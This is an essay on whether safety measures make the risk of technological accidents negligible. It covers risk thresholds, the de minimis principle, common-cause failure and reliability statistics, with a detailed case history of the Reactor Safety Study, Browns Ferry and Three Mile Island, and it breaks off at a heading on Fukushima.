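# Do safety measures make the risk of technological accidents negligible?

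## What a claim of negligible risk says, and the three objections to it

A technological accident is an unwanted event in a built system, such as a reactor, chemical plant, aircraft or laboratory, that hurts people or destroys things they value. The people who build and run these systems add safety measures, which are design features, procedures or barriers meant to make accidents less likely or less harmful. Many of them then claim that the remaining risk is negligible, meaning that an accident is so unlikely, or its harm so limited, that people deciding about the technology can ignore the risk.

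Critics usually argue that safety measures make people complacent, that rare extreme accidents make up most of the total harm, or that engineers cannot justify probabilities as small as the ones they quote. Who is right depends a good deal on the technology. But both sides use the same few ideas about risk, barriers and evidence, and much of their disagreement is about those ideas.

### Hazard, risk and kinds of safety measure

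Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE makes decisions, a hazard is the potential for harm from a thing's own properties, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a specified way. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but the size of the risk depends on its valves, nearby sources of ignition and who works or lives close enough to be harmed.

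Multiplying a risk's probability by its severity gives the expected loss, which is the average harm over many repetitions. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use "risk" to mean expected loss. A plant with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, the same as a plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000.

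Prevention, such as stronger welds or an interlock that stops a pump before the pressure climbs too high, lowers the probability of an accident. Mitigation, such as sprinklers and evacuation plans, lowers the severity. Containment is a form of mitigation that uses barriers to keep a hazard inside a plant, laboratory or computing environment after something has gone wrong. The claim that a vessel will not burst needs different evidence from the claim that nothing will get out if it does. Good prevention also means that real accidents rarely test the containment.

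### How small is negligible?

The best-known proposed threshold is one in a million, which the Open University compares to about 30 seconds in a year. HSE uses it as a guideline for the annual risk of death to any one worker or member of the public, and calls risks below it "broadly acceptable". For comparison, HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime. American agencies mostly apply the one-in-a-million figure to something other than a person's annual risk of death. *Why De Minimis?*, by the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), collects their thresholds, and several appear below beside the British ones.

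| Who uses it | What it measures | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | One person's risk of death per year | 1 in a million: broadly acceptable below this | HSE |
| HSE | A worker's risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000: unacceptable above this, with rare exceptions | HSE |
| HSE | Same, for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000: unacceptable above this | HSE |
| HSE | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more, per year | 1 in 5,000: intolerable above this | HSE |
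| US Environmental Protection Agency | Added lifetime cancer risk from an air pollutant, for the most exposed person | 1 in a million: above this the agency considers tighter standards | Adler |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person nearby, per year | About 1 in 2 million: a safety goal | Adler |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | A flood higher than the one many levees must hold back, per year | 1 in 100 | Adler |

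HSE's "one in a million" is an annual risk, while the American agency's is a lifetime risk. Over 70 years, HSE's figure adds up to a lifetime risk of about 70 in a million, seventy times the level at which the American agency begins to consider tighter standards for an air pollutant.

Most of these thresholds also concern the risk to one person, which does not show whether people die separately or together. If 60 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying each year, 60 of them die in an average year. The individual risk is the same whether 60 people die separately every year or 60,000 die together once in a thousand years. HSE has its separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more because people and governments do not regard the two patterns as equivalent.

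British law requires operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP, and HSE applies it even to "broadly acceptable" risks, the lowest category. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2001, HSE's benchmark for the value of preventing one death was about £1 million. A measure that averts one-hundredth of a death a year for 30 years therefore has a benefit of about £300,000, and an operator who refuses it would have to show that it costs well above that. The smaller the risk, the less the operator has to do to show compliance. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, requires action almost regardless of cost when a risk is intolerable and a case-specific demonstration when it is tolerable. For broadly acceptable risks, following current and relevant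 codes may be enough. An operator who calls a risk negligible, meaning that nobody need consider it, is therefore claiming more than HSE accepts.

### Ignoring small risks, and adding them up

The stronger idea, that one may ignore a risk below some threshold, is called the de minimis principle. The philosopher Martin Smith (2022) traces the term to the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). Lundgren and Stefánsson stress that ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it has still weighed that risk. Someone who applies the de minimis principle leaves the risk out of the decision from the start.

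Risks that are negligible individually can add up to one that is not. Suppose a government approves a thousand projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster during its lifetime. Each approval committee can call its own project's risk negligible. But if the projects are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about one in a thousand, and no committee considered that combined risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson take the argument to an extreme case, in which risks that every locality may ignore add up to an almost certain death. For example, if a product is in five million homes and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in each, the chance of at least one death is above 99 per cent. Applying the threshold to the whole population over time avoids this result, but then a regulator judging one new chemical must foresee all the others that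 will follow it, so the principle no longer saves the regulator any work.

The same problem arises when one person takes a small risk repeatedly. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2023) guesses that crossing a British road once without looking both ways carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who treats any risk below one in 100,000 as negligible could cross without looking every time, but over 70 years of daily crossings the risk would come to nearly one in five.

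Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in which each harm is tiny but certain. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that worsens every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they inflict severe pain, and Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected that real cases usually involve a raised probability of harm rather than a tiny but certain one. She named risk assessors, including D. Okrent and C. Starr, who had argued that because particular events are improbable, nobody need worry about a set of them that could together do great harm.

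Ignoring minute probabilities causes difficulty even in a single decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst who ranks paints for a playground by health risk alone. Two paints are alike except that one has a minute probability of giving a child cancer. If the analyst ignores that probability, the paints rank equally, although the one that could cause cancer is plainly worse.

Defenders answer that no decision can weigh everything. A volume from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, notes that a cut-off appeals to an agency that must regulate a whole class of substances but lacks the resources to deal with the least worrying ones. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) quotes a reply in which Terje Aven and a co-author also defend the principle as useful in practice. Adler concedes part of this. A perfectly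 rational decision-maker, who could think without effort, would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, so an outcome's weight would shrink smoothly as its probability fell, with no cut-off below which it counted for nothing. Real officials have limited time to think, so some cut-offs may be justified as rules of thumb, but Adler found no way to tell which ones.

For hazardous technology I doubt the reply reaches far.

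A cut-off for negligible risk saves effort only where it is easy to tell that a risk falls below it. For a reactor or a laboratory, most of the effort goes into establishing that the risk is one in a million, so ignoring the risk after that saves little.

### The arithmetic of barriers

Engineers usually reach probabilities as small as one in a million by multiplying the failure probabilities of several barriers, none of which has to be especially reliable. The method relies on defence in depth, which means using barriers in succession so that harm follows only if all of them fail. For example, a plant might have an automatic shutdown, a relief system and a containment building, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

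If a single cause, such as a loss of electrical power, also disables all three barriers once in 1,000 demands, the probability of harm becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in 1,000. Over a million demands, the power loss would cause about 1,000 accidents, and separate failures coinciding would cause about one. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several barriers that the analysis counted as independent. The power loss is ten times rarer than the failure of any one barrier, but it accounts for nearly all the risk. A fourth barrier of the same quality would barely reduce the risk if it needed the same electricity.

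In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018), Keith Miller, a safety engineer from the oil and gas industry, lists shared causes of failure that are harder to see than a power cut. Risk calculations for process plants multiply the probabilities that detection, shutdown, depressurisation and water deluge will fail. But these systems may all depend on the same permit system, the same maintenance policy, the same budget, or one incompetent technician who has worked on each.

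### What a clean record proves

An operator may instead argue that the risk is negligible because nothing has ever gone wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If each of n independent trials has the same failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 100, and a claim of one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure.

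The true rate may be far below the bound. A system that fails once in a billion trials would also be expected to pass a hundred without failure, so the record can't be used to distinguish it from a much less safe one. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, which may not be true if equipment ages or staff change. Pooling the records of many plants raises n quickly, but is valid only if the plants and the accidents are of the same kind. Miller complains that databases of industrial leaks hold at most two entries for some of the large leaks that matter most. Analysts fill the gap by extrapolating from small leaks, but most of those are caused by worn seals and loose gaskets, while the disasters came from brittle fracture, overpressure or design errors.

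For most large technologies, nobody will ever have three million trials, so the risk estimate has to come from a model. One such model is a probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combines the failure rates of the components and people involved in each.

### The case for safety measures

Commercial aviation does have the trials. Lewis estimates that a jet engine fails roughly once per 400,000 flight hours, and considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound for fatal crashes from that cause. Such crashes are rare because airliners can reach an airport on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Buildings collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structure-years for similar reasons. Each precaution alone averts very little, and a pilot who skips one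 refresher course will almost certainly not crash as a result. But accidents stay rare because pilots and inspectors don't treat this as a reason to skip precautions.

Domestic gas, a hazard in millions of kitchens, is another example. HSE put the public's annual risk of death from it at one in 1.51 million in the late 1990s.

Defenders can also accept that common-cause failures happen and still argue that multiple barriers reduce the risk. Even with the power loss included, the three barriers above let through one accident in 1,000 demands, while a single barrier would let through at least ten. Defenders can add that doing without a technology also causes casualties. HSE observes that electricity kills a number of people in Britain each year but saves many more through light, heat, lifts and life-support machines. Gordon Woo argues in *Catastrophe risk engineering* that open calculation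 is the remedy for official promises of absolute safety, because it obliges engineers to state the margin they actually have. On this view, engineers can achieve, measure and maintain a negligible risk, and refusing to credit it would treat careful and careless operators alike.

### The objections at full strength

Complacency is reduced vigilance, spending or doubt that follows from believing a system is safe. Users may behave more riskily because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Operating organisations may postpone maintenance, cut training, or start treating a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. Regulators may look less closely at a plant whose calculated risk is low, and this can happen even if they are diligent. Under the sliding scale in HSE's chemical guidance, the required demonstration is shorter when the estimated risk is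 lower, so an estimate that is wrongly low also reduces the scrutiny that might have exposed it.

The complacency objection is strongest when the estimate depends on vigilance. A failure rate of one in 100 for a barrier assumes that somebody inspects and repairs it. If managers trust the combined estimate of one in a million for three such barriers, cut the inspections, and let each barrier's failure rate rise to one in 30, the combined rate rises to one in 27,000, about 37 times higher. Neglect is also a common cause of failure, since the same managers look after all three barriers. Even so, one in 27,000 is far better than having no barriers. It takes much less complacency to make the claim of negligible risk false than to make the measures useless, which would happen only if people's behaviour cancelled all the protection they provide.

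Miller (2022), in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, describes a case from his own plant, which handled huge quantities of flammable gas and liquid and had run for 30 years without a serious fire or explosion. (By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years.) Then a water-treatment building exploded, killing no one. The building stood outside the risk contours, the lines that mark levels of calculated risk on a site map, because it was supposed to hold only water. A separator vessel upstream had failed and let liquid hydrocarbons into the water system. Vapour built up in the building, and a heater that was not certified as explosion-proof ignited it. Miller calls the risk calculation a root cause because it focused attention on the areas with the most densely packed equipment and did not account for this kind of accident. This is a single account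 by an engineer who later campaigned against such calculations, and one could as easily blame the people who failed to identify the hazard. The two explanations are compatible, though, because the map gave those people a reason not to look there.

The objection from extreme accidents is that a rare accident can be severe enough to account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a plant has small accidents that kill one person every ten years, and a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000. The small accidents contribute 0.1 deaths a year to the expected loss and the large one contributes a full death, so about nine-tenths of the expected harm comes from an event that will almost certainly never appear in the plant's record. Halving the small accidents would greatly improve that record but lower the total expected loss by less than 5 per cent. Losses of this kind have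 a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, granted that someone who worries about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death may be irrational, but thought that few people would say this of a nuclear engineer who worried about an equal chance of causing a million deaths.

This reasoning goes wrong if it is applied without limit, because a large enough imagined harm would outweigh everything else, however small its probability. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find no comfortable solution. The cautious alternative implies that at some point no number of additional lives saved would justify a 0.1 per cent cut in the probability of success. Lewis suggests that such worries may apply at a probability of 10^-60 but not at one in a million or above, where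 people routinely insure and take precautions. Many of the probabilities that engineers quote for serious accidents are near or above one in a million, so the puzzle gives little reason to dismiss them.

The last objection is that the figures themselves may be wrong. An accident-free record cannot support a figure of one in a million without millions of trials, so the claim rests on a model, and the model may omit a shared cause or a whole type of accident, as the one at Miller's plant did. Few analysts would claim to make a serious mistake in fewer than one in a million long calculations. Argument failure, which means that the theory, model or calculation behind a risk estimate is wrong, can therefore be more likely than the accident whose probability they estimated. Miller cites two studies of chemical-plant assessments, one from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and one sponsored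 by HSE, and reads both as showing that the results cannot be trusted within a range of four orders of magnitude. If one in a million is in the middle of such a range, the true figure could be anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The estimate may be too high or too low, so this uncertainty is no reason to think a particular plant dangerous. But decision-makers can leave the accident out only if its probability is negligible even at the upper end of the range.

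## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

American officials called the probability of a severe reactor accident "exceedingly low" before the country had an operating commercial nuclear power plant. In 1957 Congress was deciding how far the government should insure the new industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how bad an accident could be. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven's report, WASH-740, estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling and containment also failed.

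Nobody could calculate the probability of such an accident, so the AEC polled experts. Their guesses ran from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The American Nuclear Society puts the AEC's own figure at around one in a million. With 100 reactors, the experts' range implies a yearly chance of disaster between one in 1,000 and one in ten million, and only the lower end could be called negligible. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. When Brookhaven reworked the consequences for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish the result.

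### How the 1975 study reached its figure

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a calculation to replace the poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history of the project, some AEC officials wanted it to prove reactors safe by comparing reactor accidents with other disasters. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. Sixty people worked on the study for three years, basing it on two plants that were about to start up, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

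Rasmussen's team focused on accidents that melt the reactor's core, because only melted fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity. Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces a few per cent of the normal heat. If every means of removing this heat fails, the cooling water boils away and the fuel melts.

The team drew an event tree for each initiating event, or way that trouble might start. The tree branches at each safety system in turn, one branch for success and one for failure, and every path through it is an accident sequence. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path. About 1,000 of the paths ended in a core melt.

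Few of the safety systems had failed often enough for the team to measure a failure rate, so it estimated the rates with a second diagram, the fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. In the study's illustration, a plant loses power to its safety equipment if either its alternating or its direct current fails. If each failure has a probability of 0.001, the analyst adds them to get 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree until reaching pumps, valves and human actions for which data exist. In many of the trees, mistakes in operation, testing or maintenance contributed more to the failure than broken hardware did.

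One accident sequence at Surry starts with the loss of the electricity grid. That loss also disables the plant's normal way of removing heat, so the plant must rely on a backup called auxiliary feedwater.

| Step | Estimate | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.2 a year | 1 in 5 |
| Auxiliary feedwater also fails | 1.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| The grid stays down for more than about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 6 in a million |
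| Power returns too late for the sprays and coolers in the containment building | About 0.5 | 3 in a million |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | About 0.6 | About 2 in a million |

The second step already includes a shared cause of failure. With the grid working, auxiliary feedwater would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000. Without the grid, it would fail nearly four times as often, largely because Surry's two reactors share a diesel generator that can serve only one of them at a time. So Rasmussen's team did look for common-cause failures and found some.

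A burst of this kind would release roughly 70 per cent of the core's iodine and half its caesium. To estimate deaths, the team combined each type of release with weather records from six typical sites, census figures for the people living in each direction, and a model of evacuation. They assumed that a whole-body dose of 510 rads kills half the people who receive it. They used a computer to analyse 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

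The Reactor Safety Study added up the probabilities of all the sequences and estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It put the probability of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at one in three million per reactor-year, and that of the worst accident it considered, with 3,300 early deaths, at one in a billion.

### Reactors and meteorites

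The executive summary, which far more people read than the full report, compared these results with everyday dangers. It estimated that a hundred reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many by striking an American population centre. For someone living near a plant, it put the annual risk of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion.

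By the same figures, the chance of a core melt among a hundred reactors would be one in 200 a year, or nearly one in five over 40 years, which is not negligible. The low estimates of deaths depended on what happened after the melt. The team expected the molten core to escape the containment building eventually, but usually by sinking through the floor into the ground, where soil would trap most of the radioactivity. They estimated that only one core melt in 170 would kill more than ten people within about a year.

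The comparison with meteorites also counted only deaths within a year. For each year that 100 reactors run, the study's tables imply an average of 0.003 of these early deaths, plus 0.07 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years, or roughly two cancer deaths in total. On these estimates, the headline comparison left out more than 99 per cent of the expected deaths. Two deaths a year would still be a small toll for 100 large power stations, and a footnote in the summary disclosed that it counted only early deaths. Rasmussen's team also declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable. But a reader who remembered only the meteorites would not have known that most of the expected deaths from reactor accidents were from cancer.

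### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, while the team was still revising its draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, and the foam sealing the hole caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One of the two running reactors lost all its emergency core cooling systems because the cables that powered and controlled them ran close together. Operators lowered the pressure in the reactor and used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the fuel covered with water, and the core did not melt.

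A fire started by one candle disabled these cooling systems together, although they were separate barriers on a diagram. Rasmussen's team had judged large electrical fires unimportant, partly because design rules required plants to keep the equipment and cables of different systems apart. After Browns Ferry, the team estimated that fire would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the frequency from all other causes combined. They concluded that their earlier judgement still held if Browns Ferry was typical of such fires, and noted that simple precautions could cut the risk substantially.

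A 1982 NRC study ranked the most dangerous events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* recounts that the analysts picked 52 significant events from 19,400 incident reports and ranked Three Mile Island first and Browns Ferry second.

### The review of 1978

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear matters, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study and its summary. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review led by physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They thought the study had made discussion of reactor safety more rational and given the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available.

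Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the real uncertainty was much larger, though they couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and poor statistics, including incorrect methods that Rasmussen's team had invented. They also did not accept that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. An analyst can never prove that the trees include every path to disaster, so every result of this kind remains open to doubt.

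This did not mean that the estimate was too low. The same reviewers also listed ways in which the study was too cautious, above all that it gave no credit for people improvising during an accident, as the operators at Browns Ferry had. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a television news programme, that he had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk. Frank von Hippel, a member of his group, doubted that the study's method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

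In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study cited about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one melt in 67 reactor-years. Adding military reactors brought the total to almost 2,000 reactor-years and lowered the bound to about one in 670. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 was lower still, and it depended on the model for the rest of the reduction.

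Supporters of the study answered that its errors tended to overstate the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, argued that the risk figures were most likely 12 times too high and at worst about four times too low. It also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, agreeing with the Lewis committee that the study had understated its uncertainty.

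In 1975 the NRC praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the executive summary. The commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told staff they could use the figures to compare designs or requirements, if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any decision. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

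### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor could no longer shed its heat properly, and its pressure rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds.

The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The backup feedwater pumps had started, but somebody had left valves shut on both of their lines, probably after a test two days earlier. An operator found the shut valves after eight minutes. These valves contributed little to the damage that followed,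 though they added to the confusion.

The emergency system began pumping water into the reactor automatically. No instrument measured the water level around the fuel, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water towards the open valve at the top of the tank. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill up, or they would lose control of the pressure. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow. About two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, somebody closed a second valve and stopped the leak, but the top of the core was already out of the water, and about half the fuel melted.

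Operators had made the same mistake before. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the crew recognised the leak after about 20 minutes, so the fuel survived. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same actions at full power could uncover the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. The company was still considering the issue when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

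The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that relief valves of this type had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. It also thought that years without harm to the public had turned the belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction, which helped explain why so many people had missed chances to prevent the accident. This is the complacency objection, made by investigators who had access to the people and documents involved. The near miss at Davis-Besse supports it, because it had exposed the flaw 18 months earlier and an engineer had understood it.

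The Reactor Safety Study is harder to blame for the complacency. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks were the largest contributor to core melts at a plant like Surry, causing about one in 50,000 reactor-years, against one in 300,000 for the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. The team had also stressed human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected these findings. The study had drawn attention to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but had not singled out the particular sequence. Its list of leading sequences for Surry includes the stuck valve only together with a failure to shut the reactor down.

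The containment building also held. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside that afternoon without breaching it, and most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant. Some gas escaped through an auxiliary building, and the average dose to people nearby was around one millirem, far less than a year's natural background. The Kemeny commission expected the accident to cause either no cancers or too few to detect. The Reactor Safety Study had been too pessimistic about melting. Rasmussen's team had assumed that any melting would become a complete meltdown and eventually breach the containment, but at Three Mile Island the molten fuel stayed in the reactor vessel.

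### What time can settle

The Three Mile Island accident came after only about 700 reactor-years with water-cooled reactors of this general kind, which was surprisingly early if the true rate of core melts was one in 20,000 reactor-years. Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped develop water-cooled reactors, noted in *Science and Its Limits* that Three Mile Island differed from the plants in the study, which could explain most of the discrepancy. He used "trans-science" for questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer, such as the probability of events so rare that any estimate is highly uncertain.

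Weinberg thought that experience would eventually settle how often cores melt. By the time he wrote, reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only 22 per cent. Experience could not settle the consequences of a melt, because nobody can observe how many cancers a very small dose causes. He would have preferred the Reactor Safety Study to report the exposure of lightly irradiated people without converting it into deaths.

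His practical answer was to build reactors that stay safe without relying on equipment to start or operators to act, so that much less would depend on the probabilities. He also suggested treating accidents with a calculated probability below about one in a billion a year as acts of God, with Congress compensating the victims beyond a fixed sum. Applying that cut-off would require the kind of number he thought science could not supply. An error in the number would be less troubling here than in a decision to omit a safety measure, because the victims would still receive help.

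### Safety devices that cause accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for the Kemeny commission, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. They are also tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little time to work out what has happened. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even though they may be rare.

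Perrow argues that adding safety devices can make this worse, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow's example is Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in the project, its builders fitted zirconium plates beneath the core to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown. On 5 October 1966, a plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted.

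A new barrier can therefore raise the risk even if it is reliable. Suppose two existing barriers fail together once in 10,000 demands, and a third would fail in only one out of 100 of those cases. If the third barrier itself starts an accident that bypasses the other two once in 5,000 demands, adding it about doubles the total risk. Perrow's theory does not supply the numbers needed to tell whether a real device would have this effect, and he offered no way to measure complexity or coupling. Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island also harmed few people, if any.

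The main reply came from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described this work in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), which drew on air traffic control, electricity supply and American aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations invested heavily in training, used overlapping checks and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. Authority also shifted with circumstances, so that a junior sailor who sees a danger on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing. Perrow had argued that complexity calls for decisions on the spot while tight coupling calls for central control, and that no organisation can have both. The carriers seemed to combine them by switching from one to the other as needed. This view became known as high reliability theory.

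The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and so looked like a success for high reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a series of near misses, several of them involving backup systems. One such backup was an armed B-52 bomber that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station or only its communications had failed. In January 1968 a bomber on that mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. Its bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft and might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

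In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear facilities, Sagan set out three objections to redundancy, the practice of adding backups. A backup can introduce a new common cause of failure, as the bomber could have. People may also become less careful because they assume somebody else is checking, and managers may use the extra margin to run the system harder. The last two are forms of complacency, and a fault tree that treats the checks as independent would not include them.

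The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has since argued that Three Mile Island is a poor example of Perrow's theory, because ordinary management could have prevented it by passing on the warning from Davis-Besse. The evidence favours him on this accident, since Dunn had already described the interaction that baffled the operators and it could therefore have been foreseen. But on Hopkins's account, safety also depends on companies noticing and sharing such warnings. The estimate of one in 20,000 took pumps and valves into account, but not the chance that a manufacturer would fail to answer a memo.

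### What later assessments changed

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, an assessment of five plants that replaced the 1975 figures. This time the NRC convened a committee of American and foreign experts to review the work, as Lewis and colleagues had wanted. The analysts included failures that engineers had barely recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, and more of the ways one system's failure disables another. They also found new ways to recover from an accident. The NRC warned readers to treat core-damage frequencies below one in 100,000 reactor-years with caution, because the models might still omit something.

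The new assessment contradicted the earlier judgment by Rasmussen's team that fires were unimportant. For Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study, it estimated an average of about one core-damaging accident in 220,000 reactor-years from failures inside the plant's own systems, and about one in 50,000 from fire. Fire was therefore more than four times as likely to cause such an accident as the internal failures on which the team had spent most of their effort. For Surry, the estimate for internal failures was about one in 25,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 average for both plants.

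Critics thought the models still understated the risk. In August 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that risk assessments assumed plants always complied with safety rules, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year. The group also said the assessments assumed that reactor vessels could not fail and that workers made fewer mistakes than the record showed. The number of violations is a poor measure of risk by itself, since many are minor. But if analysts do leave such causes out, collecting more data on pumps and valves will not correct their estimates.

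Later research on the consequences of accidents supported the industry's position. In 2012 the NRC published new simulations of severe accidents at the Peach Bottom and Surry plants, known as SOARCA. In these simulations, radioactivity escaped later and in smaller amounts than earlier studies had assumed, which gave people time to leave, and the calculated risk of early death was close to zero.

American regulators now use such numbers mainly to judge changes. Under NRC guidance dating from 1998, a plant owner who wants to alter equipment or test it less often estimates the effect on the frequency of core damage. The NRC will normally consider a change that raises this frequency by less than one in a million per reactor-year, which the guidance classes as very small. The owner must also show that the plant keeps its defence in depth and safety margins. One in a million is well below the level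 at which NUREG-1150 advised caution, but a comparison of two versions of the same model is more reliable than either total, because many errors affect both versions equally and cancel out. They don't cancel if the model omits a failure that the change makes more likely.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and gave it until November 2026 to finish. In the order, he accused the commission of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of such caution.

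## Fukushima and the record of reactor accidents

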